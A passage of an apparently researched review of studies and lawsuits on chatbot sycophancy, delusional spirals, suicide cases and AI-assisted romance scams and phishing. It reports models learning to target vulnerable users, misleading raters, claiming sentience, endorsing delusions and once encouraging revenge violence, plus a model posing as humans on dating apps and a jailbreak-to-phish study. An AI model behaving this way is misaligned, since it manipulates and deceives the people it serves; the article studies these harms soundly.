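The experiment shows what can happen to a model that can recognise which users reward harmful replies, but not how common such users are, because Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users. They acknowledge that the smoking scenario is unrealistic. In it, users who do something harmful immediately enjoy it and rate the chatbot higher. In the therapy experiment, the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting persisted when the researchers removed this hint, but the two groups still differed in some recognisable way. Real users may be harder to tell apart, although a chatbot with memory has more information about them.

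The training was also simpler than a commercial developer's. User ratings were usually the only reward, and training continued until they stopped improving. Companies also reward accuracy and safety, which may prevent much of this behaviour if those signals have enough weight. But the experiments covered conversations of only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show whether a model would learn slower, subtler manipulation.

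Testing this on real users would mean training a chatbot to exploit them, which Williams and colleagues note could be unethical. They instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on ratings from real people led models to convince the raters that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. The study supports the claim that training on human approval can teach models to mislead people, but it doesn't show that models single out vulnerable people.

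### What flattering models do to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known human study, and it concerns quarrels. It first tested 11 models on 11,587 requests and statements. The models' replies endorsed the user's actions or plans 49% more often than people's replies did. In one set of 2,000 posts, members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models' replies sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama-3 family, so these figures describe an earlier generation of models.

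Cheng and colleagues then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot approved of the behaviour of half the participants, about as often as commercial models do, and disapproved of the behaviour of the rest. After eight exchanges, those who had received approval rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

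The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The effects were larger when people read about invented conflicts in which the crowd had judged them wrong, but it is also easier to change your mind about an invented conflict.

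In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which they made by having a second model delete any validating language. In their three-week trial with 1,364 people, participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than those who talked to the neutral one. They became less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 instead of 5.70, but spent no less time with other people. The drop in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had registered that measure only as exploratory.

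Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report an even less alarming result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which compared flattering advice with no advice. Their 1,500 participants made choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to push those choices further apart. When the chatbot was instructed to be even more sycophantic, the effect weakened, but choices still didn't move further apart than without a chatbot.

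These results are compatible. A flattering adviser can be worse than a frank one but better than none if it mentions facts the person overlooked. It may have fewer such facts to offer about a quarrel, because it has heard only one side.

### Whether people come back for flattery

People tend to like being flattered, which makes training on their approval more of a problem. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

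But people want only so much flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed the more sycophantic version of their chatbot less and considered it less useful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users' average satisfaction was 3.76 with a deliberately objective chatbot and 4.41 with an ordinary model, but satisfaction with two more sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly from satisfaction with the ordinary model. Current models may therefore already flatter about as much as most people like. If so, training on approval would mainly keep developers from making their models franker, though it could still reward extreme flattery for the few people who want more, as in the simulation.

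People can recognise heavy flattery when a researcher asks about it. Participants in the experiments for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others. But participants in the study of quarrels often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Warning people about the flattery may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them. Labels on sponsored books also did little to protect shoppers.

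### Sycophancy in 2026 and what developers changed

Newer models appear to flatter less, though most of the figures come from their developers or from tests that are hard to compare. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 gives over two-thirds fewer sycophantic replies than earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. The same article reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. On the EUDAIMONIA benchmark, which covers flattery and engagement hooks, Grok improved greatly but Claude Opus did not.

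Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. They found no steady rise in sycophancy over time, but the average model was about as sycophantic as their own chatbot, which had clearly favoured the user's side. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was still working on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

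After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. These promises address the mistake it had described. The company also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is less certain to help. If flattery makes people more willing to return, measuring satisfaction by who still uses the product months later could reward flattery too.

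OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* (Schechner, 2026) reports that one user, Brandon Estrella, started crying when he learned of the plan. OpenAI has also let users choose among personalities for ChatGPT, so that no single default has to suit everyone. But the people who most need an honest answer may be the ones who choose the flattering personality. In the three-chatbot test, most participants chose it even after trying the alternatives.

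## Delusion, dependence and self-harm: what chat logs and trials show

A single flattering reply from a chatbot rarely does much damage. The most serious reports come from people who talked to one for weeks or months and came to love it, to believe something false with its encouragement, or to rely on it in a crisis.

### One man's account of falling in love with a chatbot

In January 2023 a software engineer who had studied AI safety for several years published an account of falling in love with a chatbot. He had created the chatbot, which he called Charlotte, on Character.AI with a one-line prompt describing her as a highly intelligent AI offering a girlfriend experience. They communicated only in writing.

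He divided the experience into stages. At first he dismissed language models as autocomplete and thought that a Google engineer who believed one was sentient had lost his mind. Then some of Charlotte's answers surprised him, and he began chatting for hours without a break. It looked like a chat with a person, except that Charlotte never got tired, busy or bored. Soon he reasoned that if a human personality is only a story that a brain tells itself, Charlotte was as real as he was. When the character asked whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for his entertainment, he felt guilty, and he started planning a better model with a lasting memory, trained on their conversations.

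His attachment to the character ended by accident, when he restarted the chat with the same prompt and she boasted about manipulating people. He then got her to say that she was not the advanced AI described in his prompt, and she told him that people often fall in love with an idea of an AI.

Knowing how language models work didn't protect him. He was also depressed at the time and had just left a relationship, though he warned readers against using that to explain his experience away. It may matter more that when a reply made no sense, he had the software generate new ones until he got a clever one, so he was selecting Charlotte's personality line by line. His choices moved the conversation towards what he liked, which didn't require a company to train the model on his approval.

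He always knew he was talking to a program, and he recovered well enough to write about it, but other people have lost sight of that fact or have not recovered.

### How researchers coded 391,562 messages

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined the conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The Stanford-led team found the participants through a survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists who had investigated some of the cases. The logs contain 391,562 messages from users and chatbots in 4,761 conversations. One person's log accounts for 31% of the messages, about 208 a day over 583 days.

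Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. The researchers prefer the term "AI delusions" to the more popular "AI psychosis" because psychosis usually also involves symptoms such as hallucinations or disorganised speech, and they had no medical diagnoses to rely on. Nine of the logs contain pseudoscientific theories, such as a method for travelling faster than light, and nine contain discussions of the chatbot's sentience. One user began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character that the chatbot was playing. Another came to believe in an invention for seeing into the future and decided to notify space agencies.

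The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing one thing a message might do, such as claiming that the chatbot has feelings. There were too many messages to code by hand, so they had a version of Google's Gemini 3 read each message along with the three before it and score how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes, and 9 for those about self-harm and violence and a few others.

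To check the results, the researchers rated 560 messages without seeing Gemini's scores. Gemini agreed with the majority of the human raters 77.9% of the time, but its reliability varied greatly between codes. The table shows how often some codes appeared, averaged across the 19 people, and how many of Gemini's matches the human raters confirmed in the check.

| What the message does | Share of that side's messages | Matches confirmed by people |
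|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot brings up awakening, emergence or similar themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents what it can do | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it has feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
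| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figures for encouragement and claims of sentience are fairly reliable, but the 37.5% figure for grand significance is not. If people would confirm only 4 in 13 of all the matches for that code, the true rate would be closer to 12%. The human raters also often disagreed with each other about it. The paper also found that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, but that figure includes messages that only summarised what the user had said, as a good listener might.

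Even so, the logs contain plenty of obvious flattery. One chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. Chatbots commonly rephrased a user's remark, called it unique, and said it had great implications. A user who suggests a half-serious theory and sees it reworded more persuasively and praised has a reason to take it more seriously.

### Love, sentience and long conversations

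Eighteen of the 19 people repeatedly received messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it at least five times. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply sentience. Some users developed rituals or coded messages to check that "their" chatbot was the same one from session to session. Some users' fear that the company would erase their chatbot seemed to contribute to their delusions about AI developers.

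Moore and colleagues also report that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message with romantic interest as after one without it. This shows only that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, because the calculation compares messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. A message halfway through a long conversation always has more messages after it than one halfway through a short conversation. The romantic messages may have prolonged the conversations, but romantic interest may also have had more time to develop in long ones.

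The researchers recommend that general-purpose chatbots never express romantic or platonic interest in users or misrepresent themselves as sentient. A strict rule would be a loss for the many people who enjoy romantic fiction with a chatbot and come to no harm. But the screenwriter's case shows that software can't easily enforce a line between fiction and sincere talk, because users can cross it without saying so.

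### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two researchers read every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. Most came from very few people. Only three of the 19 logs had more than four suicidal messages, and two had more than four violent ones. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

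Within three messages of a person expressing suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their pain in 66.2% of cases, and in 56.4% it discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, Gemini classified a reply as encouraging or enabling self-harm. When people expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3% in the introduction and one chart, and 17% in another passage.

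The two figures for encouraging violence deserve little weight, as does the 9.9%, because when people checked Gemini's matches for these two kinds of encouragement, they confirmed only 3 of 10 in each. One quoted example is clear enough, though. A user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it "with her beside you".

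The low rate of discouragement is probably the more useful finding for developers. A chatbot does nothing wrong by acknowledging despair, since talking about suicidal thoughts can help people. But several users went through repeated crises while messaging, which suggests to the researchers that a helpline number is not enough for everyone. They propose having human crisis workers join such chats.

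### What a sample chosen for harm can show

These logs are good evidence that chatbots sold to the public have repeatedly endorsed users' delusions, professed love for them and claimed to be conscious, and that these users believed them. Where journalists had investigated a case, their reporting matched the logs.

The logs can't show how often this happens to users in general, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group. Chatbots may give just as much encouragement to users who come to no harm, and in that case encouragement alone wouldn't explain what went wrong for these 19 people.

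Causation is even harder to establish. Some users mentioned previous mental health diagnoses, and a person who is becoming unwell may seek out a chatbot that never disagrees. The chatbot endorsed delusions in a larger share of its messages than the users did in theirs, but this doesn't show whether the chatbot or the user started them. Chatbot messages also tend to be longer, so each has more room for a delusional claim.

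It also isn't clear that one model was worse than others. Where the model is known, 81% of the messages came from GPT-4o, which received the flattering update in April 2025, and 11.8% came from GPT-5. But GPT-4o was the default for much of the period, and the researchers had too little data to compare the two. They found GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusional content.

Olsen and colleagues reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. However, in a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues, people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a chatbot built for therapy improved more than those on a waiting list.

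### How often Claude distorts a user's view of reality

To estimate how common such conversations are, researchers need a sample not selected for harm. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and a third is at the University of Toronto.

The researchers looked for three forms of what they call disempowerment. In reality distortion, a conversation leads a person to false beliefs. In value judgement distortion, the person adopts moral verdicts that don't fit their own values. In action distortion, the person hands over important personal decisions to the model and ends up doing things they wouldn't have chosen. A transcript seldom shows what the person went on to believe or do, so the study mostly measures potential, meaning that the conversation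 could plausibly have one of these effects. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers worked from these ratings and from anonymised summaries of groups of similar conversations, and never read the raw conversations.

| Form of distortion | Severe potential | Signs in the conversation that it had happened |
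|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

The odds in the middle column come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential, so its figure for action is slightly higher than the one for severe potential.

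In the worst cases of reality distortion, the model told users they were the target of a conspiracy, a prophet or a god, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Users usually brought up the belief and asked the model to confirm it, and the distortion tended to grow as the conversation went on. The model rarely invented claims outright. The Stanford logs show a very similar pattern, although the people, the company and the method of finding the conversations were different.

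Not all of these conversations involve delusions. Moderate or severe distortion most often concerned what someone else was thinking, for instance when the model called a user's partner a narcissist based only on the user's account. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

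The signs of actual harm are fewer but more concrete. In one group of about 50 cases, users adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or sending hostile messages. Most expressed no regret. In another group of similar size, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and regretted it almost immediately, with some writing "It wasn't me".

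These rates may be too low, because people rarely return to a chat to report that its advice went badly, and because the filter missed roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The rates could also be too high. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that the model could double their number by wrongly rating a tiny share of the moderate ones as severe.

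Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, as one would expect, since models trained on people's approval learn to flatter. Such conversations also became more common in this feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the mix of people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust the model with more personal matters.

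### From rare conversations to numbers of people

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The number of people affected can't be calculated from this figure alone. If a user had 20 conversations a week, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one severe case that week would be about 1.5%. But such conversations are probably concentrated among a small group who return to the same subject repeatedly, which would mean far fewer people are affected.

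OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, describes changes the company made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. It estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also estimates that 0.15% had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", as quoted in EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*.

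ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so by The Decoder's calculation, 0.07% was 560,000 people and 0.15% was 1.2 million. Some coverage added the two 0.15% groups to get 2.4 million, but OpenAI had warned that the categories overlap, so the sum counts some people twice. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so all these figures are rough. At the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI claimed in 2026, the same rates would mean 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning, though the rates may have changed since.

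Any group of 800 million people includes many who are in crisis, so the 1.2 million figure doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made suicidal. If one adult in 500 has serious suicidal thoughts in a given week, ChatGPT's users would include 1.6 million such people even if it had no effect on anyone. If three-quarters of them mentioned those thoughts in a chat, OpenAI would find its 1.2 million. It would also find that number if ChatGPT had helped some of these people and harmed others in equal measure.

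To find out what the chatbot contributes, someone would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use it, or who used different versions. OpenAI could compare versions in its A/B tests by checking whether one group goes on to have more crises than the other.

The estimates still help show how much a chatbot's behaviour in a crisis matters. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million people, it would fail 12,000 people in a week. OpenAI says its changes reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, by its own measure. It had already announced in September 2025 that it would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. In 2026 it worked on recognising danger that becomes clear only over many messages, which it called "a difficult, long-term challenge". This seems to be the right problem to work on, since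 few of the worst exchanges in the Stanford logs would have looked alarming at the start.

### Does text protect users? The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The trial tested whether people become less attached to a chatbot when they use text than when they hear a warm voice. The researchers assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which they scored from 1 to 5.

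At low levels of use, people in the trial who talked to ChatGPT by voice were somewhat less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage shrank as use increased. The lack of a voice is therefore no reason to consider a chatbot safe. The Stanford cases and the engineer's attachment to Charlotte show how far a relationship in writing can go. But the trial can't show whether text chat made people lonelier than they would have been without a chatbot, because everyone in it used ChatGPT.

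Participants who discussed personal matters ended up slightly lonelier but tended to be less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence. People can evidently rely on a chatbot for practical help and small decisions without confiding in it.

The trial's most quoted result is that, in every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice, but participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have chatted more. An experiment could separate the two by assigning some people to a few minutes a day and others to an hour, though the researchers would need safeguards for anyone who did badly. The trial also lasted only four weeks, while several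 of the Stanford logs cover more than two years.

### The lawsuits

The lawsuits involve the gravest harms, and each raises the question of whether a chatbot caused harm to a particular person. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become obsessed with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that the company had designed a dangerous product and offered it to children. The company argued, among other things, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. Character.AI later stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, so no jury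 will decide what role the chatbot played.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over his suicide. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that it encouraged him and gave him instructions, and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argued in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about suicide. It also claimed that he had told ChatGPT about having suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 and about people who had ignored his calls for help. The family's lawyer called this response "disturbing" because, he said, Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

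OpenAI's point about the boy's history is relevant, but a boy already at risk might still have lived if the replies had been different. Judging that would require the whole conversation. OpenAI says the complaint quotes it selectively, and the logs the company submitted are sealed.

Seven more suits, filed in California in November 2025, accused OpenAI of causing dependence, delusions and suicides. In 2026 a mother sued over her daughter's death, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleged ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. On 16 October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. In two of them, the plaintiffs Mariah Hill and Garrett Works claim that months of manipulation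 by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

The third concerns Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the family's account. For almost three years he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, mostly for homework and hobbies. In January he asked it about Stoic philosophy. The family alleges that over three months it led him towards nihilism and presented death as freedom. Twenty-three days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and nobody told his parents.

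A court has grouped some of the California cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have told the court they plan to file more. No court appears to have reached a verdict in any of these cases by December 2026, so the accounts in the complaints remain allegations.

If the Habib family's account is accurate, looking only for the warning signs in the Stanford logs can miss people at risk. Habib had no known history of mental illness, no romance with the chatbot and no years of heavy use, so a system that watched for those signs would have missed him until the night he asked about suicide.

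## Fraud by conversation: romance scams and targeted phishing

In a romance scam, a criminal deliberately builds the kind of attachment that people in the Stanford logs formed with chatbots without anyone planning it. He poses as a possible partner, wins the victim's trust over weeks of messages, and then gets them to hand over money, often through a fake investment site. The first message is usually plain spam, such as a text supposedly sent to a wrong number, and most people ignore it. The manipulation starts when someone replies, because the scammer can then respond to that person's loneliness, hopes and doubts. Political campaign texts also get few replies, but a campaign gains at most a vote from a conversation, while a scammer can take someone's savings.

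### Why scammers sent unconvincing emails

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that scammers already get enough replies but lack the time to talk everyone who replies into paying. They therefore thought that an experiment computer science students often ran when ChatGPT was new, having it write phishing emails and counting the clicks, missed the real risk. In 2012 the researcher Cormac Herley had used the same shortage of time to explain why so many scam emails claimed to come from a Nigerian prince. An absurd story puts off sceptical people at once, so the scammer spends his time only on the most gullible.

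The argument can be written as a small cost model. A scammer sends M messages at a cost of c each, and a share r of the recipients reply. Each reply leads to h hours of conversation at a cost of w per hour. A share q of those who reply end up paying, and they lose Y on average. The scammer's profit is:

M × [r × (q × Y − h × w) − c]

Answering replies is profitable only if q × Y is greater than h × w. The table uses invented numbers to compare an absurd email with a plausible one, each sent to a million people. It assumes that each victim loses $2,000 and that a conversation costs $100 with a human worker (20 hours at $5 an hour) or $2 with a language model. It leaves out the cost of sending the emails.

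| | Absurd email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 100 | 1,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 20 |
| Money taken | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Profit if humans do the talking | $10,000 | −$60,000 |
| Profit if a model does the talking | $19,800 | $38,000 |

With human labour, the plausible email finds twice as many victims but loses money, because 980 people take up the scammer's time and pay nothing. With a model, the plausible email becomes the better choice, and the share of repliers who must pay for the scam to break even falls from 5% to 0.1%. Cheap conversation therefore increases the profit from existing victims and also makes it worthwhile to pursue people who would probably see through the scam.

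The model's weak point is the wage, w, because many scam companies don't pay normal wages. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Most were trafficking survivors who had been forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust by text, mostly from scripts. Once a victim trusted them, they had to pass the conversation to senior staff, who handled the money. This supports the claim that scams consist mainly of talking. But insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a language model, and the researchers heard of no company that had fully automated the trust-building.

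### A week of texting with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do this work. Their 22 participants, mostly from a university community, agreed to text two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, both asked the participant to install a harmless app.

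Participants trusted the model more than the human overall (p = 0.007, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if they trusted both equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. The model also scored higher on reliability, such as keeping promises, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the model, and one described its company as "almost addictive". When the model asked participants to install the app, 46% did, compared with 18% when the human asked.

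In a group of 22, those percentages are about ten people and four people. The difference could be due to chance unless everyone who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the model recommended a productivity tool, and some people may have had more use for the tool.

The comparison also makes the model look better in other ways. The human partners chatted as part of their ordinary jobs and had nothing to gain from success, while scam workers have months of practice and face threats if they miss their quotas. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had less reason to be suspicious than someone who gets a text from a stranger. Because participants had to chat every day, the trial can't show how many people would have stopped replying.

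Still, the trial makes it plausible that a 2025 model can keep up a false friendship for a week about as well as an ordinary person with a little training. The model's main advantage may have been its constant attention, which is expensive when people have to provide it.

After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but participants may have noticed oddities during the conversations and had no reason to connect them with a machine. One participant did ask the model whether it was using AI, and believed its excuse. If people can tell the difference once they know to look, a warning might help them more than labels helped the bookshop's customers, because someone who learns that a suitor is a program no longer has a reason to continue.

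Automatic filters are unlikely to provide that warning. The researchers generated 250 artificial romance-scam conversations, covering only the stages before anyone asks for money, and ran them through three widely used filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams but correctly identified none of the romance scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance scams, all for irrelevant reasons. Two of the three filters were designed to detect toxic language, so their failure is unsurprising. A filter that reads messages one at a time has little to detect when each message is kind and the lie is about the sender's identity.

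### Targeted phishing

Most of the work in a romance scam comes after the target replies, whereas in targeted phishing, or spear phishing, it comes before the first message, because the attacker has to learn enough about the recipient to write something believable. This makes c high in the cost model. A language model can lower c by doing both the research and the writing.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent each of 101 people one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link. Ordinary scam emails got 12% to click, and emails by human experts got 54%. Fully automated AI emails, which used public information a program had gathered about each recipient, also got 54%, and AI emails checked by a person got 56%. The groups of about 25 people were large enough to show that targeted emails beat ordinary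 ones, but too small to reliably detect a 20-point difference between the AI and the experts. The results first appeared in December 2024, so the models are old.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of this kind, with 7,700 people, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Starting from email addresses, they used software to collect personal information about the recipients, then compared personalised messages with generic ones. Personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.4, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work. BIFOLD rounds this up to "three times as effective" in the headline. Phishing Tackle, a security training company, puts the cost at about three US cents per message, which would make about $230 for all 7,700. This trial is better evidence of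 the size of the effect than the smaller one, in which targeted emails did 4.5 times as well as ordinary scam emails.

The improvement seems to come more from the personal information than from the model's prose. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails, based on a few templates, to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked, or about 4.5% of the emails. The study had no control group, and participants knew it was about emails, which may have made them careful. But the rate is no higher than in older phishing tests. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 192,840 test emails that an organisation sent to its employees between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and 12.47% of the emails led to a click.

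In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people rated AI-written phishing emails about 7.6 points out of 100 more convincing at the highest level of personal detail than at the lowest. They only stated what they would do, so the result is weak evidence about real clicks. Tailoring political arguments to the listener added less than half a point to their effect, but personal details serve a different purpose in phishing. A correct project name makes the recipient believe that the sender is a colleague.

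People who click a phishing link also don't always lose anything. In the older tests, only 2.99% of the emails that asked for login details got them. In the study of older volunteers, one person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. Trials that record only clicks can't measure how often such checks prevent a loss.

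### Scams that OpenAI and Anthropic have found

AI companies can see how criminals use their models, and they mostly report routine office tasks such as translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely based in Cambodia, that posed as law firms and offered to recover money people had lost in earlier scams. The group used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from its targets. Another group, also probably in Cambodia, ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted men who clicked the group's advertisements. People then took over and used ChatGPT to write messages pressing the men for increasingly large payments. The scammers' own records suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI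 considers the targeted advertisements a key reason the group found victims.

These cases fit the sceptical view that criminals mostly use models to save labour on old schemes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Similarly, all 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, typically to polish or translate a draft or to suggest a reply. Workers then pasted the result into the chat.

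OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) contains some of the best evidence for this view. Another Cambodian network, which OpenAI banned in 2026, used ChatGPT to write romantic messages, advertise jobs for "chatters", and keep records of workers' debts and fines. Some of its conversations mentioned attempts to escape. The job advertisements suggest that the model had not replaced the network's human workers.

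Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against the sceptical view. An app studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the apps as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy in-app coins to keep matching and sending messages. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, mainly for video calls and other things Claude couldn't do. These workers could also send replies suggested by another model.

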